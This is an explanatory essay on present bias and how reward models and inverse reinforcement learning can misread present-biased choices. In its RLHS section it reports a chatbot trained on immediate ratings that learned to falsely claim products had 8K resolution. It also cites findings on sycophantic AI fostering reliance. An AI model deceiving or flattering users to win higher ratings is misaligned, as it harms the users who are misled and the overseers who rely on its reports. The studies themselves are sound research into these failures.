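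This premium leads to β̂ in much the same way as in the gym experiment with priced incentives. The average loan was $373, and Indiana's fee caps add about $53, so a borrower who takes out another loan puts off a debt of $426. The lost reward counts for another $50 on average. If people are indifferent to risk, then

12 = (1 − β̂) × (426 + 50) × 0.2

and β̂ is 0.87. Borrowers actually disliked risk, since they valued a coin flip for $100 at only $42. They must therefore have wanted the change in their behavior by more than $12, and adjusting for this lowers β̂ to as little as 0.76.

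The researchers estimated β from the 4 percentage points by which borrowers underestimated their chances of borrowing. Borrowers thought that $100 would change those chances by 20 points, so 4 points correspond to $20, or about 5 percent of the debt. With no allowance for risk, β is 5 percent below β̂, at 0.83. The full range of estimates is 0.74 to 0.83. If borrowers were too optimistic about their income rather than their self-control, β could be as high as β̂.

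The weak point is the 20-point effect that borrowers said they expected from the reward, when the true effect was about 4 points. The method works even if borrowers' beliefs are wrong, as long as they report them truthfully, but they may have exaggerated to please the researchers. If they privately expected half the effect they reported, the lower estimate of β̂ falls from 0.76 to 0.54. Allcott and colleagues reply that 0.54 would be inconsistent with estimates from other settings, but this is reassuring only if one already expects β̂ to be similar everywhere.

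Other evidence supports the finding. When asked whether they would like extra motivation to avoid payday debt, 54 percent of borrowers said "very much" and only 10 percent said "not at all". Yet many thought a rule restricting repeat loans would be bad for them, presumably because they might need the money. An assistant could offer such a borrower a reward for staying out of debt, or a reminder before payday, while leaving the loan available for emergencies.

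### Work contracts fitted to each vaccinator

Unlike the studies described so far, *Using Preference Estimates to Customize Incentives*, by Andreoni, Callen and colleagues, used its estimates to treat people differently. Its subjects were 338 government health workers in Lahore, Pakistan, who go from house to house giving children polio vaccine. The vaccine has to stay cold, so managers want workers to give similar amounts on each day of a two-day drive.

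In the first drive, each worker divided a required number of vaccinations between the two days. Each vaccination on the second day counted as R vaccinations toward the total, where R was an exchange rate set by the contract. Some workers chose the split in advance and others on the first morning. A smartphone app recorded every visit, and workers who met their targets earned a bonus of ten times their daily wage.

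Suppose the burden of each day's work grows with the square of the amount, and a worker gives the second day a weight of 0.8 compared with the first. If the total is 180 and R is 1, the worker chooses 80 vaccinations on the first day and 100 on the second. If R is 0.8, putting off work is less attractive, and the worker chooses 100 on each day. In this simple case, the exchange rate that produces an equal split is the worker's discount factor, which is βδ for someone who chooses on the first morning.

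Andreoni and colleagues estimated such a factor for each worker from a single choice, allowing for random differences in how hard the work was. In a later drive, they based some workers' exchange rates on these individual estimates. They compared the results with alternatives including random rates, a single rate based on average preferences, and a rule of thumb that gave higher rates to workers who seemed more patient. The individually fitted rates brought workers about 30 percent closer to an equal split. Among those who chose on the first morning, when present bias could matter, the improvement was about 50 percent.

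This is the best evidence that individual estimates can be good enough to act on, even when they come from one noisy choice. It helped that the task was the same in both drives and that the contract needed only the combined weight on the second day. A worker who is always busier at home on the first morning may look impatient, but a contract based on that estimate would still even out their work, so the experimenters didn't have to decide whether the cause was β, δ or childcare.

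For the same reason, the result is weak evidence about the workers' welfare. The equal split was the health department's goal, and nobody had to show that workers preferred it. An assistant that nudged users toward their own long-run interests would have to know why they were putting off the work. Present bias was also hard to find. Workers who chose on the first morning put off only slightly more work than those who chose in advance, and the difference could be due to chance. Comparisons of the same worker across drives showed more present bias.

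The job was also harder to complete than a laboratory task. Only about half of the workers finished all the vaccinations they had taken on. Andreoni and colleagues hadn't expected this and had to change their model to account for it after registering their plans, so the exact estimates deserve some caution.

### One person, several activities

A fitted contract for vaccinations would be far more useful if the same number also described how a worker saves or eats. The estimates from different activities vary widely:

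| Activity | β | β̂ | Share of bias foreseen | Assumption that matters most |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Buying bed nets | 0.06 (naive), 0.16 (sophisticated) | 1 or 0.16, by assumption | None or all | Households meant what they said about malaria |
| Visiting the gym | 0.55 | 0.84 | 36% | A visit has a later benefit of $9.66 |
| Repeating payday loans | 0.74–0.83 | 0.76–0.87 | 76–92% | Borrowers reported their true beliefs about the reward |
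| Filing taxes | 0.92 | 1, by assumption | None | The distribution of daily costs is known |
| Using a phone | Not estimated | Not estimated | 75% | Limits remove temptation and nothing else |
| Vaccinating children | About 0.95, including δ | Not measured | – | The burden of work grows at a known rate |

Each row describes different people, so the table can't show whether one person's β changes between activities. It also doesn't show that the groups differ in how biased they are, because people who expect less benefit from a workout or a bed net than the analyst assumes will look more biased than they are. This may be why the estimates from Mahajan and colleagues are so low. Agreement between two rows could likewise be a coincidence.

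Comparisons within one person are more informative but still hard to interpret. In the phone study, the average participant wanted to spend 22 percent less time on Facebook, the same time on email and maps, and slightly more on music and podcasts. β may differ between apps. But since temptation equals (1 − β)h, a single β would produce the same pattern if an hour on Facebook had worse later effects than an hour of music. The laboratory difference between tedious work and payments is clearer, but it may reflect properties of money more than properties of the participants.

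Andreoni and colleagues cite several studies in which laboratory measures of time preference correlate with credit card debt or with interest in commitment, but they add that none of these studies has a model of how strong the correlation should be. A correlation could help an assistant guess which users are more likely to be biased, but it wouldn't justify assuming that a β of 0.7 estimated from chores also applies to spending.

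Noise makes it hard to tell whether a person's β is stable across activities. Two measurements can't be expected to agree better across activities than within one. If each person had the same β in two activities, and both measurements were as noisy as the grocery customers' exchanges, the correlation between them would be only about 0.2 to 0.33. A correlation of 0.25 could therefore mean that β is perfectly stable, or that it is moderately stable and was measured a little more accurately. To distinguish these possibilities, researchers would have to measure the same people several times in each activity.

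Self-knowledge seems to carry over between settings even less well than β might. In the payday study, experienced borrowers predicted their ordinary borrowing correctly but were no better than beginners at predicting how they would respond to the unfamiliar reward. Allcott and colleagues think people learn about themselves in one setting at a time, and faster when the stakes are high and the feedback is clear. This would help explain why borrowers foresee most of their bias and gym members only about a third of theirs. An assistant that finds its user realistic about money should still check their forecasts about exercise before relying on them.

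## What a reward model learns from present-biased choices

Companies that train AI assistants usually don't measure β. They collect people's choices between pairs of replies, fit a reward model that gives each reply a score, and train the assistant to write replies that score well. The reward model has no term for present bias, so any such bias in the choices ends up in the scores.

### From choices to scores

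The usual formula is the Bradley-Terry model, named after two statisticians who published it in 1952. If replies A and B have scores r(A) and r(B), the probability that a person chooses A is

P(A) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

If two replies have equal scores, each has a 50 percent chance of being chosen. A reply that leads by 1 point has a 73 percent chance, and one that leads by 2 points has an 88 percent chance. To fit the model, a developer starts with arbitrary scores and adjusts them until the recorded choices are as probable as possible. In practice, a neural network calculates the scores from the text, so the reward model can also score replies that nobody has compared.

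With a single pair of replies, the fitted lead is the log odds of choosing one reply over the other, as in the models of choice histories. If 62 percent of people choose A, its lead is ln(0.62/0.38), or about 0.5. The formula treats all remaining variation as noise, so it would give the same lead if 62 percent of people always wanted A and the others always wanted B.

*A Regret Minimization Framework on Preference Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) argues that people who compare unfinished work also imagine how it will turn out, and prefer one version even when neither has an immediate advantage. The paper therefore objects to the common practice among developers of interpreting the score as the immediate reward from a reply. Scores also include some of the benefit that people expect later. If those people are present-biased and are choosing for themselves, the scores include only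 β times that benefit.

### An answer now or a lesson for later

Suppose a student brings a homework problem to an assistant, which can give a finished answer or a guided lesson. The answer is worth 4 to the student now and nothing later. The lesson is worth only 1 now, because it takes effort, but 5 later, when the student has to solve similar problems alone. As in the gym example, β = 0.5 and δ = 1.

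When choosing, the student values the answer at 4 and the lesson at 1 + 0.5 × 5 = 3.5, and so picks the answer 62 percent of the time. By the long-run criterion, the lesson is better because it is worth 6 and the answer is worth 4. A reward model fitted to these choices will rank the answer first, and more choices of the same kind will only make that ranking more certain.

Training an assistant on the reward model's scores can leave the student worse off than their own inconsistent choices would. When the student chooses, they take the lesson 38 percent of the time and get 4.8 on average by the long-run criterion. An assistant that always produced the highest-scoring reply would always give the answer, which is worth 4 by the same criterion.

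If the assistant asks on Sunday about Monday's homework, all the consequences are in the future. The answer is worth 0.5 × 4 = 2 and the lesson 0.5 × 6 = 3, so the student picks the lesson 73 percent of the time. The full long-run lead of 2 points would make that 88 percent, but β halves the lead while the example keeps the noise the same.

If a company pools both kinds of choices, the resulting ranking depends on when it asked. In this example, the lesson ranks higher once advance choices make up more than about 35 percent of the data. The reward model's output doesn't show this dependence, because it contains only one score for each reply.

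A time-consistent student for whom the lesson is worth 1 now and only 2.5 later also compares 4 with 3.5 on the spot, and so also picks the answer 62 percent of the time. For this student, the answer really is better. As with the gym user, choices made on the spot reveal only β times the later benefit, which is 2.5 for both students, so a reward model fitted to those choices is the same for both. Advance choices distinguish the students, because the consistent student still picks the lesson only 38 percent of the time.

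Even with both sets of choices, the analyst can't determine β without knowing how much more pleasant the answer is in the moment. This difference, x, is 3 in the example, and the two percentages together imply that x(1 − β) = 1.5. So β is 0.5 if x is 3, but 0.25 if x is 2 and 0.75 if x is 6. In all three cases the lesson is better by the long-run criterion. A developer who only wants to rank the two replies therefore needs less information than one who wants to know β, provided that the reversal doesn't come from taste shocks.

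### Raters who choose for someone else

Much of the data for reward models comes from paid raters, who compare replies to questions that other people asked. A rater comparing replies to a student's homework question, for example, doesn't have to do the homework or sit the exam. Since the immediate effort and pleasure are someone else's, present bias may not affect the rater's choices at all.

In *Is Generosity Time-Inconsistent?*, Kölle and Wenner (2021) tested whether people are present-biased on behalf of others. In a three-week revision experiment, they gave 240 participants the tedious job of replacing letters with three-digit numbers. Participants divided their own work between two weeks in some choices and another participant's work in others.

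When people chose for themselves, they assigned 4.9 percent more tasks to the earlier date if they decided in advance than if they decided on the day, which put β between 0.909 and 0.916. When they chose for someone else, the difference was 1.2 percent and β was about 0.97, significantly higher than for their own work and not significantly below 1.

This suggests that raters are free of the bias, but taste shocks could also explain the result. On the day, participants know how tired they are but not how tired the other person is, so they have less reason to revise that person's plan. Either way, choices made for someone else lack an influence that pulls people's own choices toward the present. Leaving that influence out is an improvement if it is bias, but a loss of useful information if it is knowledge of how the user feels that day.

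Raters also have their own interests, because skimming a long lesson is easier than checking it. Kölle and Wenner included choices in which participants divided work between themselves and another person, and found no sign that people became more selfish when the work was immediate. They also found no correlation between a person's present bias in these choices and in the study's other choices. This gives little reason to expect a rater who procrastinates at home to be especially careless about a stranger's homework.

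Bias can still enter through the instructions. In *Diagnosing and Repairing Persona Collapse in LLM Advice* (2026), participants ranked six replies to a person seeking advice. In one version of the task, they judged which reply that person would most want right now, and were told to think about what would feel comforting or validating. In another, they judged which reply was most likely to help in the longer run. A rater who knows the student well will choose the finished answer when answering the first question, because the student would, and the lesson when answering the second. If a company asks only which reply is "better", each rater must decide which of these questions to answer.

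Paid raters have other weaknesses that no adjustment for β would remove. According to earlier research summarized in *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (2026), models of human preference favor longer replies, and people judge assertive replies to be more factual than they are and prefer replies that agree with the user. A rater who prefers an agreeable reply without noticing that it is wrong has made a mistake, even though the reply may look like a temptation because it is pleasant now and unhelpful later.

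### When longer sessions mean less benefit

Present bias can enter more directly when a company learns from its users' behavior. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, modeled a platform that wants to make its users happy but observes only how long they stay. They compare the platform to a host who sees a guest finish a bowl of potato chips and refills it, when the guest was hoping someone would take it away.

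In the model, a user looks at one item after another. After each item, they still want more with probability q. Once they have had enough, further items are worth nothing to them and take up their time. But each item also has a probability p of making the user go on to the next one without thinking. Kleinberg and colleagues call p the content's moreishness. The part of the user that reacts this way gives no weight to later consequences, while the rest looks ahead and decides whether to visit at all.

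Let v be the average value of an item while the user still wants more, and W the value of spending the same time elsewhere. A visit has an expected length of

1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

items, and its expected value to the user is

(v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

The first term in each formula covers the part of the visit that the user wants. The second covers the part that continues only because they are hooked, which adds to the length and reduces the value. With v = 2 and W = 1, the formulas give these results:

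| Content | q | p | Items per visit | Value to the user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.8 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| More interesting | 0.875 | 0 | 8 | 8 |
| More moreish | 0.8 | 0.75 | 8 | 2 |
| As moreish as the user will tolerate | 0.8 | 0.83 | 10 | 0 |

A platform that tried the second and third versions would see the same increase from 5 items to 8, although one change makes the user better off and the other worse off. Kleinberg and colleagues proved that if the platform can change only the moreishness, the version that maximizes time on the platform leaves the user with no benefit, as the last row illustrates. Beyond that point the user quits, even though every earlier increase in moreishness raised time on the platform.

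Moreishness isn't always harmful, because content that hooks people may also be more enjoyable. Kleinberg and colleagues consider a case in which v rises with p. Suppose v = 2 + p, with q still at 0.8. As p increases, the user's benefit rises from 5 to a maximum of about 6.5 when p is 0.55, and falls to zero only when p is about 0.9. An assistant that explains algebra with jokes may keep a student longer than they intended and still benefit them.

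The threat of quitting protects the user only because they foresee how hard it will be to stop. Suppose p is really 0.9 but a naive user believes it is 0.75, so they expect a benefit of 2 and keep visiting. They would stay for 14 items on average, the platform's longest sessions yet, and each visit would leave them 4 worse off than staying away.

In this model, the decision to visit reflects the user's considered judgment more than the decision to continue does. That suggests return visits are a better measure than session length, and some evidence indicates that the two respond to different things. *Worth the Wait?* (2026) studied how users of a site for comparing chatbots reacted to slow replies. When the first reply took about twice as long as usual, the share who asked a second question fell by a little over 1 percentage point, while the share who came back within seven days hardly changed.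 Users experience the wait immediately, and it is over by their next visit. However, the estimates for return visits are too imprecise to rule out a small effect.

Return visits are also an imperfect measure of benefit. In the model, a visit shows only that the user expects more than zero benefit, not how much. Use can also change what people want, as it did in the phone experiment. *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (2026) reports experiments in which sharing emotions with an AI made people more likely to choose an AI over a human the next time. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) reports a three-week trial of 1,364 people, most of whom discussed personal matters with an AI. On a seven-point scale, those who talked to an agreeable AI were 0.37 points closer to preferring AI to friends and family for advice than those who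 talked to a neutral one. The main reason seems to have been that people who used the agreeable AI felt understood. A rising return rate could therefore mean that an assistant is useful, that it is habit-forming, or that its users have come to like it for reasons unrelated to the quality of its advice.

Lerman (2026) argues in *Functional Misalignment in Human-AI Interactions on Digital Platforms* that systems trained on behavior will tend to learn the wrong thing, people's quick emotional reactions instead of their considered judgments. The quick reactions are more frequent and vary less from person to person, which makes them easier to predict, so a system rewarded for accurate prediction will concentrate on them. The argument is about social media feeds, and it applies less clearly to an assistant whose users type out what they want.

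### Choosing and rating

Users also rate replies, and they may be more thoughtful when they rate than when they choose. Anwar, Dhillon and Schoenebeck (2025), in *Recommendation and Temptation*, built a recommendation method on this idea. Each item has an enrichment value u, which is what the user really wants from it, and a temptation value v, which is its immediate pull. When choosing, the user goes by

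λu + (1 − λ)v

where λ is the weight on enrichment. Ratings follow the same formula, but Anwar and colleagues assume that λ is higher for ratings than for choices.

The β-δ model fits this formula exactly if enrichment (u) is the long-run value, temptation (v) is the immediate payoff, and λ equals β. For the lesson, u is 6 and v is 1, so the on-the-spot value is 0.5 × 6 + 0.5 × 1 = 3.5, as before. For the answer, u and v are both 4, so its value is 4 at any weight. If the student's ratings put a weight of 0.8 on enrichment, the lesson scores 5 and ranks above the answer. If the weight is only 0.55, the lesson scores 3.75 and ranks below it. The ratings rank the two correctly only if the weight is above 0.6.

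So ratings can help, but a developer can't tell from the ratings how much. The assumption that people reflect more when they rate is plausible for someone reviewing a film the next morning, but less so for a student who clicks a thumbs-up before copying out the answer. Anwar and colleagues tested their method on simulated users and on MovieLens, a collection of film ratings, and it did better than methods that don't account for temptation. But film ratings don't measure how much viewers benefited from the films, so they can't be used to check whether the assumption is true.

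Their model also accounts for something a reward model misses, that people can go elsewhere. One of the three researchers once ordered the nearly four-hour *Lawrence of Arabia* from a DVD rental service, returned it unwatched after four months, and later saw it on a 15-hour flight. An assistant that offers only the full lesson may similarly send the student to another chatbot for the answer. A shorter lesson, worth 3 now and 2.5 later, has a long-run value of 5.5, compared with 6 for the full one. But on the spot it is worth 4.25, so the student would probably take it instead of leaving. Anwar and colleagues proved that, in their model, the best policy is to recommend at each step whatever brings the most enrichment after allowing for the chance that the user does something else.

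### Not knowing the consequences

A student may also choose the answer because they don't realize how much the lesson would help. This is a different problem from present bias, although the choices look the same. Suppose a time-consistent student would gain 5 later from the lesson but expects to gain only 2.5. They too compare 4 with 3.5. If the assistant could show the students what each option would lead to before they chose, their choices would differ:

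| Student | β | True later benefit | Expected later benefit | Picks lesson on the spot | Picks lesson in advance | Picks lesson on the spot, knowing the consequences |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Present-biased | 0.5 | 5 | 5 | 38% | 73% | 38% |
| Consistent, gains little | 1 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 38% | 38% | 38% |
| Consistent, misinformed | 1 | 5 | 2.5 | 38% | 38% | 88% |

Telling the students about the benefit changes only the misinformed student's choice. The present-biased student already knew about it but gives it less weight because it comes later.

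Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, developed a training method that addresses the misinformed case. They observe that someone who rates advice immediately has to guess how it will turn out, and that the advice itself can influence the guess. An AI system trained on such ratings has an incentive to make people too optimistic. Their method simulates the outcome and shows it to the evaluator before asking for a rating.

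In one experiment, a shopping chatbot was trained on ratings from a larger language model, which played the customers. Each customer needed a product with a certain feature, such as a television with 8K resolution, and had to ask the chatbot which of three products had it. The customers rated the chatbot either right after deciding whether to buy or after learning whether the product met the requirement. The chatbot trained on immediate ratings began to claim that televisions had 8K resolution when they didn't.

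Liang and colleagues then tested the trained chatbots on 200 people. They scored true utility as −1 for buying a product that failed the requirement and 0 for buying nothing. A suitable product scored the lowest price among suitable products divided by the price paid, so the best purchase scored 1.

| Chatbot trained on | Rating before the outcome (1–5) | Rating after the outcome (1–5) | True utility | Regret rate |
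|---|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate feedback | 3.74 | 2.65 | −0.16 | 64% |
| Feedback after simulated outcomes | 3.69 | 3.71 | 0.43 | 23% |

People were equally satisfied with both chatbots before they learned the outcome, but those who used the first would, on average, have done better to buy nothing. This is a serious failure of immediate feedback, but it has nothing to do with present bias (β). A perfectly patient customer who believed the same false claim about a television would have bought it too.

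Whether the method would also help with present bias depends on who gives the ratings. A student who sees the simulated exam result and rates for themselves will still discount it by half, but the experiment by Kölle and Wenner suggests that a paid rater who sees the same result and judges on the student's behalf will count it nearly in full. A rater who knows the outcome and doesn't have to do the work could therefore avoid both problems, as long as they can tell what the outcome is worth to this student.

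Waiting for the real outcome differs from simulating it because the student, like the gym user on Tuesday, then has the effort behind them. Suppose a very demanding lesson is worth −3 now and 5 later, for a total of 2, so the answer is the better choice. Just before the exam, the student has only the 5 to look forward to and may well say the demanding lesson was right. A reward model trained on such late ratings could favor lessons that are too hard.

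In *Stayin' Aligned Over Time*, Gebreegziabher, Chen and colleagues (2026) had eight people use a browser extension for two weeks. The extension prompted them to rate their real conversations with a chatbot, and to rate them again when an email suggested that they had acted on the advice, on average 44 hours later. Trust in the reply changed in 40 of the 71 resulting pairs of ratings, and fell in 32 of those 40.

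Gebreegziabher and colleagues cite time-inconsistent preferences as one reason to collect ratings more than once. But participants mostly attributed their changes of mind to new information. One had told colleagues about a workplace policy with complete confidence, then learned that the employer had repealed it. Another followed a recipe and found the instructions confusing and the portion small. Both would have given a lower rating at the start if they had known. The study had only eight participants, so it mainly shows that collecting such ratings is feasible.

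### Students with and without AI help

Homework is also where researchers have measured the later consequences most carefully. *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani et al., 2024) reports a trial in which nearly a thousand high school students practiced mathematics with one of two AI tools or with neither. One tool worked like ordinary ChatGPT. The other had safeguards, and according to Knowledge at Wharton, it drew on input from teachers and gave hints instead of answers.

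During practice, the ordinary AI tool raised students' grades by 48 percent, and the one with safeguards raised them by 127 percent. When the students later worked without AI, those who had used the ordinary tool scored 17 percent lower than those who had never had either tool. The safeguards largely removed this loss.

A developer who judged the ordinary tool by practice grades would have thought it a success. But students who used the tool that gave hints got better practice grades, so even a shortsighted measure would have ranked that tool first. In this respect, the trial differs from the answer-or-lesson example. The trial also doesn't show which tool students would have chosen, because the researchers assigned the tools.

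The students' beliefs suggest that they didn't know how the tools affected their learning. According to The Hechinger Report, students with the ordinary tool didn't think they had learned less, and those with the other tool thought they had done much better on the test when they hadn't. Students can't discount a loss they don't know about. They might also be present-biased, but the trial gives no evidence of that.

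Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, found a similar loss after only 10 to 15 minutes. In their second experiment, 585 adults solved fractions with or without an AI assistant, which the researchers then removed without warning. On the last three problems, people who had used the assistant solved 71 percent, compared with 77 percent for the others. The 61 percent of assistant users who said they had used it mainly to get answers solved 65 percent.

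This 61 percent may not reflect present bias. Liu and colleagues' participants received a fixed payment however many problems they solved, and didn't know that they would lose the assistant. Asking for the answer was a sensible way to finish the job, and a person with no present bias (a β of 1) might have done the same. In *Help Me, But Don't Track Me* (2026), 54.9 percent of students wrote, when nobody was offering them an answer, that an AI tutor should never give it directly. But these were different people with different reasons to learn, so comparing the two figures doesn't show that the same person would plan to learn and then ask for the answer.

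People seem to use AI differently when learning earns them money. Contractor and Reyes (2026), in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, gave 211 undergraduates up to 35 minutes to study an unfamiliar topic and write an essay, and told them that their performance would affect their earnings. Of those who used AI, 61 percent worked with it, mainly by asking for explanations, while only 9 percent had it do the work for them and 27 percent did both. Students with access to AI scored 7.2 percentage points higher on a test taken without it right afterwards, and 3.9 points higher a week later. The gains faded for those who had let the AI write.

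These students also estimated fairly accurately how much AI had helped them, while those without access overestimated how much it would have. So AI help doesn't always do harm later, and students aren't always unaware of its effects. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026) used much more data, from a commercial learning platform, and found that students have finished mathematics problems faster since ChatGPT appeared and have learned less from them. The study compares different problems and levels of supervision rather than using random assignment, but it covers almost three years of ordinary homework.

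To find out why students take the answer, a school could ask them on Monday which tool they want for Thursday's practice and ask again on Thursday. Before the second choice, it could show a random half of them how earlier students had scored with each tool. If the scores changed what students chose, some had been misinformed. If many students who saw the scores still switched from the lesson to the answer, present bias would be a likely reason, though being tired on Thursday could also make them switch.

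## Inferring goals with an explicit model of the bias

A reward model fitted to the student's choices ranks the finished answer above the lesson because it doesn't represent present bias. The natural fix is to model how a present-biased person with given goals would choose, and then look for the goals that best explain the student's recorded choices.

Inferring goals with an explicit model of the bias is a kind of inverse reinforcement learning. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a designer supplies a reward function, which assigns a number to each action in each situation, and a program searches for the behavior with the highest total reward. Inverse reinforcement learning infers the reward function from behavior. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) reports that Google Maps used it to learn route preferences from 110 million trips and improved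 the quality of its routes by 16 to 24 percent. The paper also shows that the usual formula for choice probabilities in inverse reinforcement learning is the same one economists use for choice histories.

Both fields usually assume that people plan well, apart from some noise. That assumption may do little harm for driving, where people feel most of the effects of a route within the hour. It is worse when the benefits come much later.

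### Two walks to lunch

Work on this approach goes back to *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2016), which simulated people walking through a small grid of streets to find somewhere to eat. Each meal brings one payoff on arrival and another a step later. An outcome d steps away counts for 1/(1 + kd) of its full value, where k sets the strength of the discounting. This hyperbolic curve leads to changes of mind much as the β-δ formula does.

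For illustration, let k = 1. A donut is worth 6 on arrival and −4 a step later, and a vegetarian meal is worth 2 on arrival and 4 a step later. From the starting point, the options look like this:

| Destination | Steps away | Value at the start |
|---|---|---|
| Nearer donut shop | 4 | 0.53 |
| Second donut shop, on the short route to the café | 5 | 0.43 |
| Vegetarian café by the short route | 7 | 0.69 |
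| Vegetarian café by a longer route that avoids both donut shops | 9 | 0.56 |

Alice, who is naive, sets off for the café by the short route. One step from the second donut shop, she values the donut at 1.67 and the café at only 1.30, so she stops for the donut. Beth, who is sophisticated, foresees that she would do the same and takes the longer route.

Evans and colleagues infer someone's goals by assigning a prior probability to every combination of tastes, beliefs, discounting, self-knowledge and noise, then using Bayes' rule to give more weight to the combinations that make the observed walk likely. Someone who simply wanted a donut would have gone to the nearer shop. If Alice knows about both shops and finds them equally good, her walk implies that either her choices are very noisy or she is naive. If she is naive, she must prefer the café to the donut, but not by enough to walk past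 the donut shop. With the numbers above, the café's later benefit has to be between about 2.6 and 5.8.

Evans and colleagues also gave the program three walks by one person, who ended up at a donut shop twice and at the café once, by the longer route. The program assigned a probability of 0.59 to the person preferring the café. A version that did not model time inconsistency inferred that the person preferred donuts and treated the café visit as noise.

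They then compared the program with human judges. Of 50 people who saw the same three walks, 54 percent thought the person preferred the café. In another experiment, 120 people saw a walk like Alice's or Beth's, knowing that the walker knew the area and had usually gone to the café. These judges rated giving in to temptation, or avoiding it, as the most plausible explanation. Without that background, both the judges and the program favored more ordinary explanations, such as Alice not knowing the nearer shop was open or preferring the second shop's donuts.

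This agreement shows that the program interprets behavior roughly as people do. It doesn't show that either is right, and Evans and colleagues wanted a better standard than human judgment. The 0.59 also depends on the prior, and it rises if the prior makes very noisy choices less likely. Some explanations fit every possible record equally well, such as a biased gym user with a large benefit and a consistent one with a small benefit. Bayes' rule leaves the relative odds of two such explanations where the prior set them, however long the assistant watches.

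### Three ways to handle a gym membership

In *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting*, Skalse and Abate (2025) worked out how much such a program could learn if it already knew exactly how the person discounts. Their example is also about a gym. Buying a membership has a reward of −1, exercising the next day has a reward of −16, and the benefits the day after that have a reward of 30. Going home has a reward of 0. The person weights a reward t days away by 1/(1 + t).

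On the first day, the plan to buy the membership and exercise is worth −1 − 16/2 + 30/3 = 1. On the second day, exercising is worth −16 + 30/2 = −1, so going home is better. A naive person therefore buys the membership and then goes home. A sophisticated person foresees this and doesn't buy, because buying and going home is worth −1. Skalse and Abate add a third type, the resolute person, who buys the membership and sticks to the plan to exercise.

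Suppose an assistant knows the fee, the effort and the discounting, but not the benefit. If a resolute person goes to the gym, the benefit must be above 27, since otherwise the plan would not have been worth making. If a sophisticated person doesn't buy, the benefit must be below 32, since otherwise they would have expected to go and so would have bought. The naive person's behavior is the most informative, because buying shows that the benefit is above 27 and going home shows that it is below 32.

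Skalse and Abate then add noise to the choices. As in the models of choice histories, unlimited data are enough to infer exactly how much more a person values one option than another in each situation. For naive and sophisticated people, they prove that nothing else about the rewards can be inferred, because any reward function that preserves these differences fits the data equally well. They leave the resolute case open, because a resolute person's choice can depend on how long ago the person made the plan.

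### A rival that fits just as well

These differences don't determine what would be best for the person under another way of discounting. Skalse and Abate prove this by building a rival reward function. They start with a situation that the person's choices can make more or less likely, such as having a membership. They add x to the reward for getting into it and subtract x/d from the reward of every option available there. Here d is the weight the person puts on the next period relative to the present one, which is ½ in the gym example.

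When the person decides whether to buy, they discount the later loss of x/d to exactly x, and it cancels the gain. Once they have the membership, all their options are worse by the same amount, so their ranking doesn't change. With x = 6, the rewards are as follows:

| | Original | Rival |
|---|---|---|
| Reward for buying | −1 | 5 |
| Reward for exercising the next day | −16 | −28 |
| Reward for going home the next day | 0 | −12 |
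| Reward for enjoying the benefits | 30 | 30 |
| Value of buying to a naive person | 1 | 1 |
| Value of buying to a sophisticated person | −1 | −1 |
| Advantage of exercising over going home, on the day | −1 | −1 |
| Value of buying and exercising, by the long-run criterion | 1.67 | −0.33 |

The person in the last column enjoys signing up and then resents the membership all the next day, whether or not they exercise. No record of purchases and visits under these conditions would distinguish them from the original person. But the original person should buy the membership and exercise, while this one should never buy it.

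The weights 1, ½ and ⅓ are exactly those the β-δ formula gives with β = 0.75 and δ = ⅔. The table applies the long-run criterion by setting β to 1, which changes the weights to 1, ⅔ and 4/9.

The main theorem covers almost every environment in which the person faces a limited number of steps. Suppose an assistant wants the policy that is best when rewards are discounted by a constant factor γ for each period of delay. Unless γ = d, any true rewards have rival rewards that produce the same behavior but have a different best policy. This is because the assistant values the change in rewards at x − γx/d, which is zero only if γ = d. Otherwise, a suitable x can reverse the ranking of two options.

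For someone with β-δ preferences, d is βδ, while the long-run criterion requires γ = δ. The assistant then values the change at x(1 − 1/β), which is zero only when β = 1. So any present bias leaves the best long-run policy unidentified, even if the assistant knows both β and δ. Setting γ = βδ would avoid the problem with this rival, but the assistant would then treat the person's bias as ordinary impatience and apply it to every future day. Skalse and Abate also proved that this choice fails in some environments, because a rival can move rewards between more distant dates.

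The same ambiguity is well known for people without present bias, but it causes much less trouble there. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) shows that behavior in a single environment reveals rewards only up to shifts of this type. An assistant that aims for what is best for a consistent person discounts the future as that person does, so the shifts cancel for the assistant as well. They cause problems when the assistant evaluates the future differently from the person it has observed, as the long-run criterion requires.

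Some rivals are implausible. In the table, the advice changes only if x is above 5, which would mean that the person gets a pleasure of more than 4 from paying for a gym. An assistant that knows even a little about how people feel about gym fees could rule this out, but other rivals are harder to dismiss.

### Why economists find a single answer

The theorem is compatible with the economists' result that exactly one set of payoffs fits a choice history once β and δ are fixed, because the economists first set the payoff of one option to zero in every situation. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) presents setting a payoff to zero as one of two standard ways to resolve the ambiguity, and stresses that the ambiguity comes from the model, not from any particular estimation method.

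Assuming that going home has a payoff of zero rules out the rival in the table, where going home has a payoff of −12. But the economists' assumption has to hold in every situation, including the day after exercise, when the person has nothing to choose and enjoys the benefits. If doing nothing always has a payoff of zero, that day's payoff of 30 has to be removed as well.

For the sophisticated person, the only rewards that meet the assumption and match the behavior are −1 for buying, −1 for exercising and 0 for everything else. On the day, exercising is still worth 1 less than going home, and buying 1 less than not buying. But these rewards give exercise no later benefit, so the assistant would wrongly conclude that the person is right to avoid the gym.

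The loss of the 30 could go unnoticed because that benefit doesn't affect any later choice. If exercise made the person more likely to join a hike at the weekend, the log would contain some evidence of the benefit. But a benefit that someone only feels, such as sleeping better or being less anxious, doesn't show up in a record of choices. An assistant would have to ask about it or measure it with something like a sleep tracker.

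### Goals, mistakes and simplicity

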